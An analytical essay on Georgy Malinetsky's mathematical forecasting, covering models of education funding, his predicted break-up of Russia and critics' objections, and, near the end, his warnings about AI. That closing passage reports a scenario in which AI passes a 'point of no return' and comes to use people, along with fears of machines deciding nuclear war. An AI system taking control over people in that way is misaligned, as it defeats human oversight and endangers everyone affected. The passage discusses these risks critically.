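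Malinetsky and Kurdyumov use self-organised criticality to explain where power laws come from. Physicists usually illustrate this theory with a pile of sand. Grains fall one at a time until the slopes are so steep that the next grain may move a few others or set off a large avalanche. The pile reaches this state by itself. They extend the theory to the earth's crust, stock exchanges and society, where one failure can likewise cause another.

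They also looked for warning signs. In some equations whose solutions have rare spikes, a slowly changing quantity shows that the system has entered a dangerous region well before a spike. Their evidence for real disasters is weaker. One type of curve, which combines growth that accelerates towards infinity at a finite time with ever faster oscillations, fits both the Dow Jones index before the crash of 1929 and the chloride in spring water before the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The usual version of this curve has seven adjustable numbers, including the date of the catastrophe, so a close fit after the event proves little.

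### The higher-education model

In 1994 the Russian education ministry and the World Bank asked the Keldysh Institute to assess a planned credit of two billion, presumably dollars, for rebuilding Russian higher education. They wanted to know what the Bank's proposals would lead to in five, ten and twenty years. Math-Net.Ru lists 1995 and 1996 preprints on this work.

The large-scale model also appears in *Synergetics and Forecasts of the Future* (1997), which Malinetsky wrote with Kurdyumov and the physicist Sergei Kapitsa. The book had reached its third edition by 2003, and a second volume deals with education, demography and forecasting. Kapitsa studied world population, which for a long time grew at a rate roughly proportional to its square, as in the blow-up equation with β = 2.

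As Malinetsky and Kurdyumov describe it, the education model follows a country through three variables: its resources, its output, and its science and education taken together. A computer calculates the next values of all three from the present ones. The outcome also depends on a time lag and on the economy's receptivity, or how readily it adopts new ideas. Improvements in science and education take three to five years to affect the economy, so a government that cuts their funding saves money at once but harms the economy later. For receptivity, they rate Japan at 10, the United States at 8, Western Europe at 6 and the Soviet Union at 1.

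They ran three scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana republic" | A resource-rich country invests in science, but its receptivity is zero | Science flourishes without helping the economy, and output ends at the level that renewable resources can support |
| Innovation | The economy is receptive | Knowledge replaces the original resources as the source of growth, much as in Japan |
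| Cuts | The economy is receptive, but funding for science and education falls by half during the rapid growth | Science is too weak to help when output starts to decline, and the country ends up as in the first scenario |

The third scenario is a trap in which the country is too poor to pay for science and stays poor because it has no new technology. Below a certain level of funding, science and education no longer affect the economy as a whole.

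The mechanism is plausible, and it explains why a small increase in funding might achieve nothing. But it depends heavily on receptivity, a single score that the modellers set by hand to represent everything that helps or hinders the use of an invention, from management to competition. The curves are in arbitrary units, so they show the order of events but give no dates or sums for Russia. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov say that the World Bank's own models produced roughly the same picture. They say the disagreement was about aims, because the Bank's experts thought a stable economy with low productivity would be normal for Russia.

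### Opinion polls and ancient Rome

The two also wanted a "social barometer" that would reduce hundreds of survey results to the handful of indicators a politician can keep in mind. They borrowed the techniques from earthquake prediction. They found in national polls on mood and family finances that Moscow and St Petersburg often reacted to events in the opposite way to the rest of the country. They admitted that data were the weak point, because a computer needs long, accurate records to learn from, and these were missing almost everywhere.

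They used simulation to study history. The historian Arnold Toynbee had imagined a world in which Alexander the Great never came to power and Rome never rose. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov report computer calculations of population density in the ancient Mediterranean. In 96% of the runs, Rome arose and history went as it actually did. In the other 4%, Rome did not arise and Greece developed faster.

They call such models "rather conditional" and say that these contain only elementary links between natural, social and demographic factors, far fewer than historians know of. The percentage needs even more caution, because it describes how often the model produced Rome, which depends on its rules and on how the modellers varied the runs. The paper does not give the number of runs, and 24 out of 25 would yield the same figure as 9,600 out of 10,000. The real Mediterranean had only one history, so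 nobody can check the 4% against it.

### The debate at the Presidium

The *Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences* published the paper and the discussion of it in its second issue of 2001. The paper also warned that Russia might collapse. In the discussion, the academicians mostly asked about method.

Yuri Izrael, a meteorologist, asked whether the limit on prediction was due to missing data or missing theory, or was a matter of principle. Malinetsky answered that it was as much a matter of principle as the limits in quantum mechanics. This claim is stronger than the formula for the horizon supports, since under that formula a forecast can be of any length if the data are good enough. The limit becomes absolute only if smaller errors also grow faster, as Lorenz argued in 1969 for the atmosphere. When Izrael asked for a definite figure, Malinetsky said that his group had once settled on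 three weeks and that visiting American specialists had agreed.

Robert Nigmatulin, a specialist in mechanics, suggested that uncertainty also comes from thresholds and from replacing billions of quantities with seven or eight equations. Malinetsky accepted both but called chaos a deeper cause, since Lorenz's three equations have a finite prediction horizon without either. He was right about Lorenz's equations, but Nigmatulin's second point matters more for a three-variable model of a whole country, because nobody knows the true equations and most of the quantities are missing. The physicist Alexander Andreev, who liked the talk, added that a system can become unstable through something its model leaves out, and that no amount of work on the model will then reveal the danger. A model that works within a channel may therefore fail to show where the channel ends.

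The atmospheric physicist Georgy Golitsyn observed that averages over long periods and large areas are easier to forecast than single events, and he asked for examples from other fields. Malinetsky agreed that climate is easier to predict than weather but gave no example from another field. Instead, he described a planner's paradox, in which the best strategy for five years may be useless after ten and "simply criminal" after twenty.

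Rivner Ganiev, another specialist in mechanics, was the harshest critic. He said that synergetics had no common models or methods, only fine analogies, and that economists and sociologists should treat such simple models with great caution. The economists' own models were hardly more accurate. Gennady Mesyats reported that three of the Academy's institutes had estimated annual growth under the government's new programme at 1%, 0% and 1%, while the government's estimate was 5%. The economy grew by about 5% in both 2001 and 2002.

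The chemist Viktor Kabanov recalled an earlier talk in which Malinetsky had said that science and education would hold up for a while after a funding cut and then collapse, and he asked how many years Russia had left. Malinetsky replied that the study had mainly concerned education and had established a funding threshold, but he gave neither its value nor a date. His group had advised raising funding several times over, and officials had called the forecast too gloomy. "Unfortunately, the reality proved to be close to our predictions, if not gloomier still," he said. He thought a similar analysis of science was possible in principle, but nobody had asked for it and his group could not afford to buy the data.

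Official Russian statistics only partly support his claim. Between 1995 and 2000 the number of people employed in research fell from about 1.06 million to 0.89 million, which fits a forecast of decline. Over the same years the number of university students rose from 2.8 million to 4.7 million, although enrolment does not measure the quality of teaching. In 2000 the economy grew by 10%, largely because of expensive oil and a cheap rouble. That growth does not refute the model, because, below the threshold, output no longer depends on science and education. A proper test would need the threshold as a share of national income and a date by which the damage should appear.

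## Public forecasts about Russia and writing on artificial intelligence

In late summer and early autumn 2008, newspapers around the world reported that mathematicians in Moscow had predicted the break-up of Russia. The reports named Malinetsky, and in January 2009 he set out the forecast himself in the Russian computer magazine *Computerra*.

Eight years earlier, he and Kurdyumov had given a similar warning in their paper for the Academy's Presidium, writing that Russia was at risk of collapse within about ten years. Worn-out equipment would cause a series of industrial and social disasters. Rising energy prices would ruin manufacturing and make transport so expensive that the country would break up. "Given the present trends", they wrote, Russia would lose its sovereignty and disintegrate, and the Russian people would "disappear from the historical arena".

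### Five symptoms and a map

In *Computerra*, Malinetsky named five symptoms of disintegration. *Russia Heading toward 'Semi-Collapse'*, an English summary on the website of the Latvian newspaper *Diena*, describes them. Inequality had grown so much that many people felt they had no say in how the country was run. Incomes in the richest region were more than 25 times those in the poorest, and researchers consider a ratio of five or more a danger to a country's unity. Travel had become so expensive that many Siberians no longer went to central Russia for weddings or funerals, and firms in the Far East were turning to Asian markets. Sons did not want to repeat their fathers' lives, which Malinetsky also counted among the causes of the Soviet collapse. Religious and ethnic divisions were also growing.

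He also saw danger from abroad. He thought oil and gas prices were likely to keep falling as customers looked for substitutes, and that foreign politicians would act on the idea that Siberia should belong to all humanity.

Malinetsky wrote that calculations had made it possible to map the break-up. The North, Eastern Siberia and part of Western Siberia would come under American influence, Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands would go to Japan, and part of the Far East would fall under China. A Muslim enclave would arise on the Volga and a North-West Republic around the Kola Peninsula. In *Действительно ли Россия близится к распаду, как предсказывают математики?* ("Is Russia really close to breaking up, as mathematicians predict?"), Eduard Belyaev (2009) quotes Malinetsky's caveat that the map showed what would happen if events continued by inertia, without outside intervention. To avoid the break-up,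 Russia would have to make "super-efforts".

### Chernavskii's model

The only method Malinetsky named was the dynamic theory of information developed by the physicist Dmitri Chernavskii. In this theory, information includes conventions such as languages, currencies and ideologies. A convention becomes more valuable to its users as more people adopt it, so rival conventions compete. In a simple version, *u* and *v* are the numbers of people in one place who hold two rival conventions:

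du/dt = u − b₁uv − au²

dv/dt = v − b₂uv − av²

Each group grows by recruiting, and *a* measures how much crowding slows it down. The coefficient b₁ measures how much the first group loses through contact with the second, and b₂ measures the reverse. If b₁ and b₂ are both larger than *a*, one convention normally drives out the other. The first wins if, at the start,

u/v > (b₁ − a)/(b₂ − a).

With a = 0.5 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, the larger group wins. If b₁ rises to 1.5, the first group loses unless it starts more than twice as large as its rival.

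To make a map, a modeller lets the people at each point mix with their neighbours. The equations then become a reaction–diffusion system, which Malinetsky had studied since his twenties. Territories form, each with its own convention, and the border between two of them tends to move towards the weaker side. Such a model could easily produce a map of a country in pieces, but the coefficients determine where the borders go. For Russia, the modeller would have to choose, for example, how strongly Japanese influence displaces Russian influence on Sakhalin.

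### Belyaev's critique

Belyaev found the list of five threats logical and was willing to accept it, but he objected to the step from the threats to the map.

Belyaev could not find the original source of the 2008 reports, and the *Computerra* article did not explain how Malinetsky's group had reached its conclusions. He had to guess which of Chernavskii's papers contained the model, and he apologised in advance in case he was wrong. Without the equations and data, nobody can repeat the calculation or tell whether the map came from the model or from the modellers' own views on geopolitics.

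Belyaev also complained that nobody had defined or measured the variables. His main example was a companion article in *Computerra* by Sergei Malkov, who concluded that a state becomes more stable when it has less internal conflict and a common external enemy. Belyaev replied that thousands of people had said this without mathematics, and that nobody had measured the "degree of antagonism" in Malkov's model. He found the same gaps in Malinetsky's article, which had no worked-out theory of how states interact and did not explain what a "phase transition" would mean for a real country. Measurement matters because, as the example above shows, a moderate change in one coefficient can reverse the outcome.

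Belyaev next cites Malinetsky's own statement that the space of possible states of a society has so many dimensions that researchers cannot picture all the ways it might develop. Belyaev takes this as an admission that prediction is impossible. That goes too far, because Malinetsky's theory also allows for predictable channels. But the theory treats revolutions as jokers, so by Malinetsky's own reasoning a detailed map of a country's break-up should be among the least reliable forecasts.

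Finally, Belyaev accused Chernavskii, Malkov and Malinetsky of using mathematics for ideological ends. In the paper that Belyaev took to be the source of the model, Chernavskii and his co-author concluded that the West, and above all the United States, "was, is and will be" Russia's enemy. They reasoned that two different kinds of information are bound to be hostile to each other. This hostility is an assumption that the equations above do not require, because two conventions can coexist if b₁ and b₂ are both smaller than *a*. The charge is weaker against Malinetsky, who could use Chernavskii's equations without sharing his politics.

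Belyaev also thought Malinetsky was careless with statistics. In an earlier *Computerra* article, Malinetsky had written that births fall below replacement level once a country has more than 3.5 kilowatts of generating capacity per person. Belyaev pointed out that such a correlation calls for a search for an intermediate variable, possibly wealth or city life. He thought mathematical models could suggest possible outcomes in the social sciences, but that only a specialist in the subject could judge which was likely.

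### How the forecasts turned out

Malinetsky's forecasting record is poor by the standard he himself proposed. When the academicians discussed a bill on forecasting at the Presidium, he said forecasters should submit their work to a commission and find out whether their method works "primarily from whether or not your forecast has held up".

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2001: collapse threatens within about ten years | Russia held together, and its economy was about 60% larger in 2010 than in 2000 |
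| 2009: oil prices are likely to keep falling | Oil rose from about $45 a barrel in January 2009 to an average of about $110 in 2011 |
| 2009: Japan gains Sakhalin and the Kurils, and new states arise on the Volga and around Kola | None of this has happened, but the forecast had no date |
| 2009: the United States and China gain influence over Siberia and the Far East | Nobody can score this without a measure of influence |

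The condition "given the present trends" is only a partial defence of the 2001 forecast. Two of the trends that Malinetsky and Kurdyumov named did continue. According to official statistics, the wear of Russia's fixed assets rose from about 39% in 2000 to 47% in 2010, and energy became much more expensive for Russian industry. Serious accidents also occurred, including one at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in 2009 that killed 75 people. Russia still did not break up, so the link between these trends and a break-up was weaker than they thought. A defender of the forecast could reply that two other trends changed, because high oil prices raised state revenue and the Kremlin took power back from the regions.

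The 2009 map is harder to refute because it gives no date for the break-up and Malinetsky did not say what would count as inertia. Any new policy, war or sanction could therefore explain why the break-up has not happened.

The symptoms were also weak indicators. If a fivefold gap between regions is dangerous, a 25-fold gap should have been disastrous. The choice of measure may partly explain why it wasn't. Belyaev describes the gap as one in regional output rather than incomes, and output figures make thinly populated oil and gas districts look far richer than their residents are.

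### Designing the future

Malinetsky wanted his warnings to change policy. *Designing of Future and Modernization of Russia* (Malinetsky, 2010) presents a set of "imperatives" for the country as results of systems analysis and mathematical modelling. But getting from a model to an imperative also requires choosing a goal and showing that a particular policy would reach it.

In the Presidium paper, Malinetsky and Kurdyumov forecast collapse and set the goal of surviving as a sovereign state. Their policy was to bring back something like the Soviet State Planning Committee, with modern methods of forecasting and monitoring. The new body would work out what resources Russia had, compare strategies and set out the chosen one in physical quantities as well as money. Part of the economy would move from raw materials to high technology. They wanted a programme on the scale of Roosevelt's New Deal.

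They also argued that the state must be the only customer for the innovations Russia needed most, such as affordable food and medicines, housing, roads and safer technology. They thought the government relied too much on markets and small businesses. Their example was the Proton plant in Zelenograd, near Moscow, which supported many smaller firms. Together, these enterprises contributed about ten times as much as they received from the state. The example is a good reason to study how firms depend on one another, but it does not show that the state should be the only customer. The paper contains no calculation comparing Russia's prospects with and without the new planning body.

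Malinetsky wrote the essay *Мировоззрение. Россия. Будущее* ("Worldview. Russia. The future") around 2024 for the Izborsk Club's journal. In it he quotes the physicist Zhores Alferov's remark that science does not create goals but helps to achieve them, and he defines ideology as a combination of a desired future and a long-term scientific forecast. His main forecast is the United Nations projection that Russia's population will fall to 112 million by 2100. He concludes that Russians must have many more children and that the country needs a strong central state and a sizeable army. He gives the current birth rate as 2.5 children per woman, presumably a slip for 1.5, since he says that a population needs 2.1 to replace itself.

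The essay also cites the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev's forecast that Russia would have 600 million people by 2000. Malinetsky uses the figure to show how far the country has departed from its earlier path. Mendeleev's error is an equally good reason to be cautious about century-long forecasts, including the one for 2100.

Designing the future has also become a conference series at the Keldysh Institute, subtitled "Problems of Digital Reality". The third meeting took place in February 2020. Malinetsky edited the proceedings of the February 2024 meeting, which include a paper by Podlazov on statistical methods for detecting invented election results. In *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* ("The social and humanitarian contexts of artificial intelligence"), Ivanov and Malinetsky (2026) report that government bodies took great interest in this line of research but have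 not yet used it.

### Handing decisions to machines

Malinetsky worked on neural networks in the 1990s, but he now writes about AI mainly as a danger to culture and society. In *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial intelligence as a problem of culture"), Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) warn against letting AI settle what they call the "last questions", above all whether to start a nuclear war. They argue that military systems are becoming too fast for people to supervise, so a computer error could decide the fate of the world. They call for international limits like those on chemical and biological weapons, and they want society to decide what to give to AI and what to keep for people.

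One of their arguments for human judgement fails because it wrongly assumes that no calculation can show which choice is better for a suspect deciding whether to confess to a crime or deny it. In their example, two suspects get three years in prison each if both deny the crime and one year each if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets five years and the other goes free. Denying is always better for the individual. He goes free instead of serving one year if the other confesses, and serves three years instead of five if the other denies. Yet two suspects who reason this way get three years each when they could have had one. People can end up with this worse result as easily as machines can, so the risk of very fast mistakes is a better reason for keeping AI away from nuclear weapons.

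By 2026 the recommendation was broader. Ivanov and Malinetsky want AI to be an assistant with clearly defined tasks, not a "master" or a "joker". They recommend managing AI like any other risk, by listing the possible scenarios, estimating how likely and how harmful each one is, and acting to prevent the worst or make them less likely. They don't give numerical estimates for any scenario.

The two men illustrate their worst case with a diagram of intelligence over time, measured by IQ, though they concede that life is not an IQ contest. In the diagram, people first teach AI, then the two learn from each other, and after a "point of no return" AI teaches and uses people. They also write that some AI systems already have an IQ of 150–160, which only about one person in 2,000 reaches. By that measure, AI has already overtaken almost everyone, yet they describe this as a future danger.

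They also doubt that anyone can build "trusted AI". They write that a programmer can in principle find and fix every error in an ordinary program, but that nobody can correct a neural network that has learned the wrong thing. They illustrate the problem with Newton's method for solving z³ = 1, which replaces a guess *z* with (2z³ + 1)/(3z²) and repeats the step. The equation has three solutions: 1, −0.5 + 0.87i and −0.5 − 0.87i. Starting from −0.79 leads to the first, from −0.79 − 0.01i to the second and from −0.79 + 0.01i to the third. They argue that a tiny change in input can similarly make a network recognise the wrong thing.

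The comparison is loose, because an image-recognition network usually computes its answer in one pass, without repeated corrections. But the weakness is real, and researchers have known since 2013 that changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify it. The claim that nobody can correct a network is exaggerated, since developers can retrain it, but retraining is unreliable. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that training meant to make models behave well "often generalizes poorly".

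### Work, culture and schools

Malinetsky expects AI to take away much of people's work. His main source is the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose forecast he has restated more strongly over time. According to the 2020 article, AI would be technically able to replace 40–50% of American workers within 10–15 years. In *Искусственный интеллект и революция в культуре* ("Artificial intelligence and the revolution in culture"), Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025) write that half of American workers will lose their present occupations. The later claim is stronger because employers do not automate every job that a machine could do.

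Neither version can be tested before about 2030. The evidence so far points to a smaller effect, concentrated among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Malinetsky worries more about what people will do without work. He compares them with the idle citizens of late Rome, who demanded bread and entertainment and would not defend their city. The 2025 article adds a theory from the psychologist Eric Berne, who divided the personality into Child, Parent and Adult. Malinetsky and his colleagues argue that computers strengthen the Child, who expects someone else to know what to do. They write that Western elites plan to rule this childish world through an "electronic prison" of constant surveillance.

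As evidence, they cite milestones from a book by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, such as a trillion sensors connected to the internet. But those milestones are forecasts rather than a plan, since they came from a survey that asked executives when various technologies would arrive.

The article also says that chess culture ended when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Malinetsky and his co-authors had written in 2020 that interest in the game had fallen catastrophically. But Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022. People kept playing chess after computers became better at it, which is a hopeful sign for other activities that AI masters.

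As a remedy, Malinetsky and colleagues propose a shared national goal for the next 20 to 50 years and a reformed education system. They would abolish Russia's standard school-leaving examination, give teachers more authority and teach fewer things more thoroughly. They also suggest a school subject devoted to understanding people.

Their evidence that Russian education has collapsed is weaker than they think. They cite a 2018 international mathematics test in which Russian 15-year-olds scored 488, one point below the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also claim that NATO countries defeated the Soviet education system in every post-Soviet state, but Estonia, a former Soviet republic, came eighth in the table they cite.

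### What AI can do

Malinetsky's descriptions of AI are sometimes inaccurate. In 2025 and 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, had never been shown a game played by people. That version first learned from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone.

Other statements soon became outdated. Early in 2026, Ivanov and Malinetsky wrote that AI could not yet program very well. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the best public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, largely in software. Ivanov and Malinetsky's article also mentions a teacher's alarm that AI could solve school olympiad problems. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games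 Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

This progress makes his advice harder to follow. People give up little by limiting AI to a short list of tasks when it programs badly, but they give up more with every job that it learns to do better than they can. Ivanov and Malinetsky do not say which tasks should be on the list or who should enforce it. They treat AI as one part of a larger national project and say that the project's success depends on science, education and technology. They refer readers to their 2024 book on a strategy for Russia.
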